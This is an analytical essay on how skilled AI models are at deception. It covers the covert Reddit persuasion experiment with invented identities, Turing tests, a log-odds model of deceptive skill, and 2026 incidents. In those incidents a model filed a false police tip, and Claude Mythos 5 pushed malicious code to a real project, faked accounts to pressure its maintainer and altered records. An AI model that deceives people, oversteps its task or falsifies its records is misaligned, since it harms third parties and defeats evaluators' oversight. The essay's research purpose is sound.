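The human figure of 2.7% covers everybody who replied directly to a post, including people who wrote only a couple of sentences. The AI usually wrote more. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses an archive of the AI's comments that the forum's moderators later released with Reddit's permission. The median comment in it has 226 words, compared with 59 for all comments in the older collection used by Nabhani and colleagues. Munger objects that the comparison between the AI and humans controls for neither effort nor truth, since few people would write that much for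 a stranger and an invented story may be more convincing than what really happened.

The researchers counted a person's comment as successful if a delta appeared anywhere in the exchange below it, even if the decisive argument came later. This rule favored the human commenters. The AI's lead remained after the researchers accounted for any advantage it gained by replying quickly, before other people could make the same points. The lead also held across topics and levels of readability.

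The researchers responded to the complaint about casual commenters mainly by comparing the AI comments with those of experienced users. These users had written at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment and had earned at least 30 deltas before that year began. The personalized comments had a higher success rate than 98% of these users, the generic comments than 96%, and the community-style comments than 75%.

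Munger calls the percentiles "completely meaningless", which seems too harsh. People who have earned 30 deltas know what works on the forum, and very few of them succeeded as often as the AI did. But they were unpaid, wrote for their own amusement and picked their own discussions, so we can't tell from the comparison how well they would do if they tried their hardest. The contests with paid debaters and canvassers are better evidence on that, and the AI's lead in them was much smaller than sixfold.

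The percentiles can't support the abstract's claim that the results approach thresholds that experts associate with existential risk from AI. They describe success with people who had publicly asked for counterarguments, and even among these people, more than four in five of the personalized comments received no delta.

The tournament gave the AI another advantage over human commenters, who post whatever they have written, because the AI posted only the draft that a model judged best out of 16. In the British trials, choosing among a dozen or more candidate replies made a small model about 50% more persuasive. If the tournament helped nearly as much, single drafts would have earned deltas noticeably less often than the 17% or 18% in the table. The selected comments are still the right thing to measure for anyone worried about propaganda, because 16 drafts cost a propagandist hardly more than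 one. They are less suitable for judging how well a model argues when somebody simply asks it for a reply.

### The discarded posts

More than half of the posts, 583 of 1,061, dropped out of the results. Munger calls this a classic case of post-treatment bias, which arises when researchers select data based on something that happened after the treatment and may have been affected by it. If posters tended to delete discussions in which the AI's comment had failed, the remaining posts would make the AI look more persuasive than it was. Munger thinks this could explain the whole effect.

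A rough calculation suggests that it can't. The abstract doesn't give the size of each group, but if the three were equal, the 478 surviving posts produced about 70 deltas:

478 ÷ 3 × (0.180 + 0.168 + 0.090) ≈ 70

In the worst case for the AI, none of the 583 discarded posts would have earned a delta, and its success rate would be 70 out of 1,061, or about 6.6%. That is still 2.4 times the human baseline.

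That is too pessimistic, because it lowers only the AI's rate. Posts disappear for reasons unrelated to the AI, such as the poster losing interest and never replying to anyone, and human comments on those posts would earn no deltas either. If the human baseline also comes from surviving posts, and human comments were spread evenly over all posts, including the discarded ones, counting the discarded posts as failures for everyone would cut the human rate from 2.7% to about 1.2%. The AI's rate, averaged over the three conditions, would then still be 5.4 times the human rate.

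Munger could be right about the whole effect only if people's comments on the discarded posts had succeeded nearly 10% of the time, far more often than on the other posts, while the AI's comments there had never succeeded. It is hard to see why that would happen.

A cruder count doesn't depend on which posts survived. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas, a rate of 7.7%. That is 2.8 times the human baseline, close to the pessimistic estimate. It may be too low for a different reason. Reddit had hidden some accounts' comments from other users, and the total may include these comments, which nobody could have rewarded.

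The AI probably outperformed the average commenter by a factor of between two and a half and five and a half. Figures in the upper half of the published range come only from the two most successful conditions and assume that the deletions didn't skew the results.

### Other programs on the forum

The researchers couldn't be sure that everyone else on the forum was human. The Atlantic notes that their analysis assumes nobody else was using AI to improve their arguments. If AI did help some commenters, 2.7% overstates the rate for unaided people, and the AI's true lead over them was larger.

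Cory Alpert and David Adams of the University of Melbourne suggest in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* (2025) that some of the posters may have been programs, in which case the AI was partly persuading other AIs. Nobody knows how many such posters there were. If they awarded deltas at random, they would have helped human commenters as much as the researchers' accounts. But another language model had picked each of the researchers' comments in the tournament, and posters that were themselves language models might well have favored the same kinds of comments.

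### What a delta measures

Posters on r/ChangeMyView lose nothing by awarding a delta. Members pride themselves on being open-minded, so a poster may award one to thank someone for a thoughtful reply or to look reasonable to other readers. The people who post there are also unusually willing to be persuaded.

Politeness and openness raise the success rates of human commenters too, so they don't explain the AI's lead by themselves. They could explain part of it if posters felt more obliged to someone who had apparently spent half an hour on a reply. People tend to feel they should acknowledge a long reply that begins by granting a point. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 73% of the AI's comments conceded or agreed with something the other person wrote, although 93% also disagreed with or corrected them.

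A more basic limitation is that the measure records that a poster's view changed but not how much. Unlike the persuasion trials, the Reddit experiment had no before-and-after ratings, and a poster who reversed their position gave the same symbol as one who admitted a small exception. The 18% therefore can't be converted into points on a scale of agreement. Nobody checked later whether the posters still held the new view, and in the contests with expert persuaders most of the shift had disappeared within ten months.

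On the other hand, posters award deltas publicly, and they weren't paid to read the arguments. They could have ignored the comments, as people usually do.

### Invented identities and experiences

When the forum's moderators made the experiment public, they said the AI's accounts had posed as, among others, a rape victim, a trauma counselor specialising in abuse, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reprints several of the comments at length. In one, an account poses as a man whom a 22-year-old woman sexually exploited when he was 15, and who has mixed feelings about it two decades later. In another, an account poses as a domestic violence shelter worker who has seen "firsthand" how talk of men versus women hurts the most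 vulnerable.

These examples are the ones that shocked people, so they don't show how common the practice was. To get a count, Jaidka and Ahmed had the language model Llama 3.3 70B label each of 1,532 released comments for how the writer tried to gain credibility.

| What the comment contained | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| A reference to an outside source, such as a law or a study | 74.8% |
| An appeal to the writer's own experience | 64.7% |
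| A reference to the other person's identity | 46.1% |
| A claim to an identity of the writer's own | 42.9% |
| A claim to formal credentials | 3.9% |

A language model hasn't worked in a shelter or been to a hospital, so any first-person experience it reports is invented. If the labels are right, about two thirds of the comments contained a false statement about the writer. Most of these statements were probably much less dramatic than the moderators' examples. One comment defended ordinary workers' political judgment by saying that the writer worked in tech and had met construction workers who explained social issues better than most political analysts.

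The models rarely claimed a degree or professional qualification. They mostly posed as people who had lived through something relevant. Such claims are harder to challenge on an anonymous forum, because readers can't politely ask for proof of a childhood assault the way they can ask for the source of a statistic.

The 43% figure for claimed identities is better supported than the 65% figure for personal experience. Jaidka and Ahmed reviewed 100 of the identity labels by hand and found no systematic errors, but for appeals to experience they relied on an earlier study's validation of the same method. They also conclude that the AI used both outside sources and personal experience far more than people on the forum do, but this comparison is indirect because the figures for people come from earlier studies of other comments. They counted references to outside sources without checking them, so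 it is unknown what share of comments made false claims about the world rather than about the writer.

The abstract doesn't make clear whether the researchers told the models to pose as particular people. The models may have done it unprompted, since people on Reddit constantly argue from their own lives and a model that imitates them will do the same. The researchers did mislead at least one of their models. The prompt for guessing users' personal details, which appears in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and told the model not to worry about ethics or privacy. A researcher was supposed to review each comment, and hundreds of false identities stayed up, so the experiment is poor evidence about uninstructed deception, even if the models produced some of the lies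 without being told to.

### Whether the lies earned the deltas

The researchers never compared falsehoods with truths, so their data don't support Munger's claim that they found falsehoods more effective at changing people's minds. They randomly assigned posts to receive generic, personalized or community-style replies, but they didn't randomize whether a reply used a false identity. The models decided when to invent one, and presumably did so more often on subjects where it seemed relevant, such as sexual violence or race. Posters may award deltas more or less readily on those subjects regardless of who replies.

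The released comments can't settle the question either. Jaidka and Ahmed point out that the archive doesn't show which condition or model each comment came from. They also found that the comments combined tactics, with some claim to authority in nearly every one. A comment that mentions the writer's years as a nurse may also cite a study, concede a point and run to 226 words, and any of these could be why it won a delta.

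Earlier research on the forum gives some reason to doubt that the invented stories did much to persuade people. Nabhani and colleagues cite two analyses of r/ChangeMyView, one of them their own, in which the presence of a story was not strongly related to success. But those comments were written by people, and most of their stories were presumably true, whereas a model can invent the ideal experience for each argument. To test whether that helps, researchers would have to post the same arguments with and without the invented experience, assigned at random, and an ethics committee seems unlikely to approve that now.

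All the comments deceived readers by hiding that an AI wrote them. The forum bans undisclosed AI, so its members had good reason to assume that a person was writing to them. None of the accounts in the experiment disclosed that they were AI, so the effect of that assumption is also unknown. In controlled tests, labelling a message or a chatbot as AI has made little difference to how persuasive it was, but a label might matter more on a forum whose members come specifically to talk to people.

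### Who noticed the accounts

According to the abstract, users "never raised concerns" that an AI might have written the comments. The researchers take this as a hint that networks of AI accounts could easily blend into online communities.

Reddit's own systems did much better than its users at detecting the AI accounts. Ho (2025) reports in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that the researchers started with 34 accounts and Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them within the first two weeks. Shadow-banning hides whatever an account writes from other users, though the account can still be used to read the forum. The other 13 accounts continued, posting about 10 to 15 comments a day on a forum that averages 7,000.

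The two findings are compatible, because software that looks for fake accounts can use signs that readers never see, such as how and when an account was created. The bans show that the researchers' accounts were easier to detect than the abstract suggests, and that most of the comments users failed to question came from accounts that the filters had already missed. They don't show that the writing was recognizable as AI.

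The absence of public accusations also can't show how many users had doubts about the accounts. When the moderators announced the experiment in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), they had to explain that members could discuss the fake accounts in that thread without breaking the forum's Rule 3. Anyone who suspected a commenter of being a bot in an ordinary discussion therefore had reason to keep quiet or report it privately.

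The 657 comments that claimed an identity came from 33 accounts, or about 20 each, so a reader who checked an account's history might have found one person claiming several incompatible lives. Account names were another possible clue, as the comment written "as a Black man" came from an account called genevievestrome. But people have little reason to investigate a stranger who has written them a thoughtful reply, and readers in experiments struggle to recognise AI text even when that is their only task.

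### Consent and the aftermath

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the members on 26 April. By then the moderators had filed a complaint with the university, asking it to apologize and to promise that the results would stay unpublished. They wrote that they would have refused permission if anyone had asked. They also objected that the researchers had switched from the "values based arguments" in their application to personalized ones without going back to the ethics committee.

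The university's committee had reviewed the project in April 2024 and called it exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The advice was not binding, and the researchers went ahead without telling participants and broke the forum's rules. They argued that asking for consent would have made the experiment unrealistic, because real propagandists don't disclose what they are doing and people behave differently when they know that someone is trying to persuade them.

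Ethics committees sometimes waive consent for reasons like this. The bioethicist Samia Hurst sets out the usual conditions in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). The risks must be no greater than those of daily life, there must be no other way to answer the question, the knowledge must be worth it, and participants must learn about the study as soon as possible and be able to withdraw their data. Hurst would also have required the moderators' permission, as someone studying pupils needs the school's. She thinks that posing as a trauma therapist probably meant the study was not low-risk.

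Amy Bruckman, who has studied online communities for more than two decades, told The Atlantic that the experiment was the worst violation of internet research ethics she had ever seen. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested the persuasiveness of its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on unsuspecting people. That method, however, can't show how people react when they believe they are talking to another person, which is what the Zurich researchers wanted to know.

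The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but initially defended publication, arguing that the insights were important and the risks minimal. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. Within days the researchers had apologised, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data. The ethics committee announced stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities before experiments start. Reddit told Research Live that it had improved its tools for detecting fake accounts.

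The abstract survives because Retraction Watch, which covered the study in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, downloaded a copy before public access ended. Because the full data were withdrawn, outsiders can't check how the researchers calculated the human baseline, why more than half of the posts disappeared, or whether the comments with invented identities earned more deltas than the rest.

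## What the cases show about skill at deception

Members of r/ChangeMyView did not know they were in an experiment, while visitors to the Italian science festival knew that one of their two suspects might lie. People who suspect nothing are easier to mislead, so a fair comparison of the results has to account for these conditions.

| Case | Target | Warning | Questions allowed | Deception instructed | What counted as success | Result |
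|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-party Turing test, GPT-4.5 with persona | Students and online workers | Knew that one witness was a machine | Yes, for five minutes | Yes | Interrogator picks the machine as the human | 73% of games |
| RogueAI detective game | Festival visitors | Knew that one suspect might lie | Yes, up to eight | Allowed but not required | Player shuts off the honest suspect | 43% of games |
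| False tweets by GPT-3 | Online quiz takers | Had to judge whether each tweet was true | No | Yes | Reader fails to recognise the tweet as false | 11% (8% for tweets by people) |
| False headlines with deceptive explanations | Americans online | Knew an AI wrote the explanations, but not that some were deceptive | No | Yes | Belief in the headline rises | +1.0 on a scale from 1 to 5 |
| Scam emails, 2024 trial | Mostly students | Had agreed to receive marketing emails | No | Yes | Recipient clicks a link | 54% (same for human experts) |
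| Quiz with Claude arguing for wrong answers | Americans online | Knew that the advice might not help | Yes | Yes | Quiz taker chooses the wrong answer | 46% (35% with a human persuader, about 30% alone) |
| Promoting conspiracy theories | Americans unsure about the theory | Knew that information might be inaccurate | Yes | Yes | Belief in the theory rises | +16 to +23 points out of 100 for three of four models |
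| Political contests with elite debaters | Online workers | Did not know whether the partner was an AI | Yes | No, only persuasion | Opinion moves | AI ahead by 4.6 points |
| CICERO playing *Diplomacy* | Human players | Knew that some opponents were programs | Yes | No, trained to be largely honest | Player follows a suggestion | 11% (21% for suggestions by people) |
| Reddit experiment | Forum members | None | Yes, by replying | Hidden AI authorship yes, invented life stories unclear | Poster awards a delta | 9–18% (2.7% for people) |

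The results measure different things, and some of them, such as a delta or a change of political opinion, don't necessarily involve a false belief. The conditions vary much less. None of the researchers sought out targets trained to catch deception, and hardly any targets had both the freedom and a reason to look things up. In most cases the researchers had told or allowed the model to deceive.

### From misled lay people to deception in general

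Someone could look at these results and conclude that AI models are good at deception. The argument would run like this:

1. Models often mislead lay people.
2. They succeed more because of their own skill than because lay people are easy to mislead.
3. The same skill would work on harder targets.
4. So models are good at deception in general.

Models often mislead lay people, especially about who is speaking, but are less reliable at convincing them of falsehoods about the world. Readers recognized nine in ten of GPT-3's false tweets as false, and Claude's arguments for wrong quiz answers changed the outcome on about one question in seven.

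How much the model's skill explains the results varies from case to case. Comparing AI with human deceivers helps show this, because a gullible audience makes deception easier for both. Claude did better than the human persuaders in the quiz, AI-written scam emails did about as well as the experts' emails, and CICERO did worse than the other *Diplomacy* players at getting people to follow its suggestions. ELIZA, a crude program, won only 23% of its Turing test games, so much of GPT-4.5's 73% must come from the model and its prompt. With the false headlines, however, a bare "TRUE" or "FALSE" produced about 70% of the effect, and that part required no skill.

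The human witnesses in the Turing test are an unusual baseline because they only have to be honest while the machine has to deceive, an old objection that Jones and Bergen mention. They also suggest that the witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had received instructions to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. A test in which the human witnesses also had to pretend would measure skill at deception more directly. The New Zealand researchers who had men imitate women came closest to this, and the men fooled interrogators about half the time.

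The claim that the same skill would work on people who are harder to fool has the least support. It also matters most for AI risk, because a dangerous system would have to fool its developers and testers, who are very different from festival visitors.

### Why one audience can't settle the matter

A simple model shows why more experiments of the same kind wouldn't help much. Let p be the machine's win rate. The odds of winning are p/(1 − p), so a win rate of 73% means odds of about 2.7 to 1. The natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, is zero at a win rate of 50%, positive above it and negative below it. Suppose the log-odds depend on just two numbers, the machine's skill and the audience's resistance:

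ln(p/(1 − p)) = skill − resistance

In a three-party test, the resistance includes how convincing the human witnesses are as well as how alert the interrogators are.

A win rate of 73% gives log-odds of about 1, so the machine's skill exceeds the audience's resistance by about 1. The skill could be 1 and the resistance 0, or the skill 5 and the resistance 4. Another thousand games with the same kind of people would give a more precise estimate of the difference but could not determine either number.

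Jones and Bergen tested the same programs on two audiences, undergraduates and Prolific workers. The table shows the counts of wins and losses as log-odds.

| Program | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Rise | Standard error of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 0.81 | 1.13 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | −0.19 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | −1.02 | −0.11 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
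| GPT-4.5 without persona | −0.96 | −0.32 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| ELIZA | −1.49 | −0.97 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o without persona | −1.61 | −1.08 | 0.53 | 0.46 |

If the model is right, every program's log-odds should rise by the same amount, because the program's skill stays the same and only the resistance changes. At first sight they don't. With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5's log-odds rose by about 0.3 and Llama's by about 0.8, which might suggest that GPT-4.5's skill depends less on having an easy audience. But the gap between the two rises is 0.48, and its standard error is

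√(0.284² + 0.262²) ≈ 0.39

A gap at least that large would occur by chance more than one time in five. In fact, all six rises are compatible with a single common value of about 0.6. (These calculations treat each game as independent, although every interrogator played four, so the margins are approximate.)

The students were therefore about 0.6 harder to fool than the Prolific workers, but we still can't tell how skilled any program is. Adding 3 to every program's skill and to both groups' resistance would leave the model's predictions unchanged. To predict how GPT-4.5 would do against trained evaluators, we would need to know how much more resistant they are than students. GPT-4.5 with the persona would win about 45% of its games if the difference were 1, and about 4% if it were 4.

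Groups of people can differ by much more than the 0.6 in log-odds that separates the students from the Prolific workers. When Russell and colleagues had people read articles, those who didn't use language models for writing missed 43% of the AI-written ones, while regular users missed 7%. That is a difference of about 2.3 in log-odds, nearly four times as large. It understates the regular users' advantage, because the other readers also mistook about half of the human articles for AI. Reading articles is a different task from questioning a witness, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the gap between students and Prolific workers is small compared with how much people can differ.

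The same equation shows why human baselines are valuable. If a person and an AI both try to mislead the same audience, the audience's resistance cancels out, and the difference between their log-odds is the difference in their skill. In the quiz, Claude's log-odds were about 0.3 higher than the human persuaders', whether both were honest or both were deceptive.

A model's skill at deception probably depends on the reader, and a reader's resistance on the model. One of Russell and colleagues' regular users did well against GPT-4o and Claude but badly against o1-pro. The equation can't represent this because it treats skill and resistance as single numbers. A model that has learned to exploit the habits of one audience may fail to deceive another, even if its win rate is high.

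### Jones's reading and Bergen's

Jones and Bergen, the two researchers behind the Turing test, stress different things in interpreting it. Jones considers the test a game in which the models have to lie, and UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* quotes him as concluding that "models seem to be really good at that". Bergen agrees that the models can appear human but thinks they may be less able to figure out what it would take to do so.

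The win rates support Jones's view. GPT-4.5 had to invent a life, answer whatever the interrogator asked and keep this up against a real person, and it usually won. Jones also points out that models are relatively easy to prompt into doing this.

GPT-4.5's plan for passing as human came largely from the persona prompt, which two cognitive scientists wrote. The persona raised the model's log-odds of being judged human by about 1.8 among the students and 1.4 among the Prolific workers. Without it, GPT-4.5, a leading model of 2025, was ahead of ELIZA, a 1960s program, by only 0.5 and 0.7, which could be due to chance. The basic prompt had already told GPT-4.5 to convince the interrogator that it was human, but the model lacked an idea of how to do it. According to Bergen, the models with the persona won by making the sort of mistakes a person makes.

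This limitation may already be disappearing. In the Finnish test of May 2026, GPT-5.2 succeeded with a persona prompt it had written itself. But the researchers had to ask for the prompt, so the test doesn't show that a model would write one unprompted.

Jones and Bergen are best understood as describing different parts of skill at deception. Jones is right that the models can carry out a deception in a short chat, and Bergen is right that GPT-4.5 needed help to plan one.

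### The parts of the skill

Deceiving someone can require plausible text, a good idea of what the target expects, a story that stays consistent under questioning, and claims that hold up when the target checks them against records. A fraudster who writes a perfect letter may still give himself away on the telephone or forget to forge the bank statement. The deceiver also has to decide to deceive, and some deceptions have to last for weeks.

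Nearly all the cases test whether a model can write plausible text. GPT-3 could already do this, and small models can too, so the ability is no longer much evidence of how advanced a model is.

The evidence that the models know what a target expects is weaker. Some comes from the persona prompt and some from Llama 3.3's success at making invented stories sound true, but Llama made much the same changes whatever the goal. On Reddit, replies that used a profile of the poster earned about as many deltas as generic replies, so the models either learned little about what each person expected or gained little from knowing it.

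Few cases tested a false story rigorously. The Turing test lasted up to fifteen minutes, but the interrogator had little to catch because an invented student's favourite film can't be wrong. RogueAI was more demanding because the guilty suspect had to account for events that the detective could ask about. However, the suspect faced at most four questions, and only 39% of players used all the questions they had. The hidden-role game *Avalon* is harder still because a lie also has to fit the liar's votes. Teams with an AI player did badly in that game.

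Almost nobody has tested whether an AI's lies hold up when people check them against records. The quiz takers weren't allowed to search the web, and there is no sign that many Reddit users looked through the accounts' histories, so the lies in both cases may not have needed to be good to be believed.

In the longest case, an eight-week political experiment, a chatbot secretly argued against its users' views. It kept its purpose hidden but barely changed anyone's mind, and it didn't have to maintain a false story. The Reddit accounts operated for about four months, but each exchange was short and usually with a different person. None of the cases tests whether a model could deceive someone for weeks when that person has reason to be suspicious.

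The experiments with ordinary people offer very little evidence about whether a model will start deceiving without being told to, because the researchers usually decided whether it would deceive. CICERO is a partial exception, since it sometimes broke promises despite Meta's efforts to make it honest. Two incidents in July 2026, which became known in detail in October, provide better evidence.

### A false police tip

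In the first incident, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a false tip, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it.

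The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reprints most of the tip. The tip is written as if by a witness who recalls seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, and it asks the police to get in touch if this is relevant. Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms.

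Nobody told Claude to lie to the police, but its tip looks more like filler than a plan to mislead detectives. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the page described no suspect for anyone to match, and that Claude asked the police to make contact but left the contact fields blank. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that Claude was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, though it says its view may change with further analysis.

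A law professor writing in PhillyVoice's *An AI model's false tip to Philly police* comes to a similar conclusion. On this account, the model treated the list of forbidden actions as complete, then wrote something that sounded like a typical tip, without regard for whether it was true. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the innocent explanation, but the blank contact fields support it. The Philadelphia police were less concerned with the model's intent and objected that an AI had presented invented information as if it came from a person who knew something about a murder. A detective who followed such a tip would have wasted the same amount of time whatever the model intended.

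The tip is also poor evidence about skill at deception. A spam filter stopped it, and officials haven't explained why, so we can't tell whether the filter reacted to the text or to something else about the submission. Fox 29's *Anthropic AI test generates fake homicide tip on Philly police website* reports that the police have a human review every tip, but this one never reached a reviewer.

### Fake accounts and a software maintainer

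The second incident was far more serious. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network in a cybersecurity exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that internet access was on, the usual cyber safeguards were off, and Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

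In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, into approving it. When challenged, the model altered earlier records and considered adopting another identity, as Gökmen reports in *AI models used fake identities to target real people during testing* (2026). AISI first disclosed the incident on 4 August and said it had never before seen a model deceive a real person so seriously without being prompted to. AISI and Anthropic published their detailed investigations on 23 October.

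Semafor's *Anthropic, OpenAI models attempt to fool humans* objects to the word "unprompted" because AISI was testing the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, so the models were doing what AISI had asked. The objection is partly right. AISI did give Mythos 5 a goal that involved attacking a simulated network, but nobody suggested deceiving a stranger on the internet. In the quiz and the conspiracy experiments, the experimenters supplied both the goal and the instruction to deceive. The incident is therefore much better evidence of uninstructed deception than anything in the table, though it doesn't show that a model would deceive people without a difficult task pushing it to do so.

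It is harder to say whether Mythos 5 was trying to deceive a real person, because its reasoning often described the maintainer as a simulated part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI, 2026) examined this question. The researchers returned to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added information to its summary of the work so far, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let it continue on a simulated internet or asked it about the maintainer.

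With about four such additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when it continued the task, it still attacked in every run, even with 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only three of 25 runs. Its claims that the maintainer was simulated also rested on weak evidence. For instance, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning, since the bad arguments all favoured continuing the task.

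Models differ greatly in how readily they do this. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the run from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays and three other models in 0–13%. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 other simulated exercises and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the six other models in 8% or fewer. These figures count attacks rather than lies, but deceiving a reviewer was one way a model could get its code accepted.

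Ability doesn't fully explain the differences. Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, attacked in only 0.3% of runs. Readiness to deceive is thus partly separate from skill at deception, and developers may be able to reduce one without reducing the other. The low rates call for some caution, though, because the newer Anthropic models more often suspected that their behaviour was being tested, and GPT-5.5, which never delivered an attack, mostly gave practical obstacles as its reason for stopping.

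Mythos 5 combined several of the skills involved in deception without help. It wrote the code, invented the people and adapted its story when it met resistance. The attempt failed because, according to an AISI statement quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, a human maintainer caught the malicious code and refused to approve it. Unlike the lay people in the experiments, the maintainer had expertise and could inspect the code itself, whatever the fake accounts said about it. This was only one maintainer, and a busier one might have let the code through.

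### What trained evaluators can do

A lay participant in these experiments usually has one conversation and then has to decide. Trained evaluators can do much more. In AISI's investigation, the researchers could return to the same moment repeatedly, change one piece of information and see whether Mythos 5 behaved differently. They could also read the reasoning it produced before it acted, and compare its answers to direct questions with what it did when it continued the task. Somebody chatting with the model for five minutes would never see that the two contradicted each other.

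In RogueAI, players often asked the two chatbot suspects about timestamps and access logs, but they had no logs to read, only the chatbots' accounts of them. Candussio and colleagues suggest that the players did poorly because they examined what the suspects claimed, while the useful signs were in how the suspects answered. An evaluator with transcripts of many sessions could learn those signs, as the researchers' classifier did, and in a real investigation could also read the access log.

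Checking records works even when the liar's text is perfect. The law professor in PhillyVoice notes that Anthropic found the police tip in late September while reviewing its own test records. It would have found the tip just as easily if the text had fooled a detective. But the tip was two months old by then, so records help only if someone reads them in time. Test records are also weak evidence of what models do in ordinary use.

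Järviniemi and colleagues relied heavily on Mythos 5's written reasoning and its answers to questions, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how to verify either. They also warn that false justifications in a model's reasoning can make its misconduct harder for monitors to catch.

In the simple model, all these tools add to the target's resistance, but nobody has measured by how much. The experiments with lay people barely tested the skills that matter most against evaluators, such as keeping a story consistent with logs and across repeated runs. A high win rate against students therefore gives little reason to expect either a high or a low win rate against evaluators.

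### Whether the skill comes early

Hinton argues that models learn manipulation from human writing, which suggests that they should become skilled at deception early, as a by-product of learning to write. Candussio and colleagues similarly argue that models' competence at dialogue almost directly makes them effective at deceptive dialogue when someone prompts or trains them for it. Hagendorff found that the more advanced models of 2023 could solve puzzles about false beliefs, which is consistent with this view.

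The critics doubt that such results show the model's own skill, because people had done much of the planning and the model carried it out. Shkolnikov makes essentially this point in objecting to Hagendorff, as does Bergen in a remark about the Turing test.

The cases support Hinton on the parts of the skill that are closest to writing. GPT-3 could produce believable falsehoods before it could reliably do much else, and later models argue more persuasively than champion debaters. AI players' poor results at *Avalon* suggest that the critics have the stronger case on the parts that require planning. A system would depend on planning to hide something from its developers, so early success with lay people isn't a sign that this kind of concealment is close.

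But the gap between the two may be closing. Most of the experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers largely supplied the plans. Mythos 5 came up with the fake accounts by itself while working on an unrelated task.
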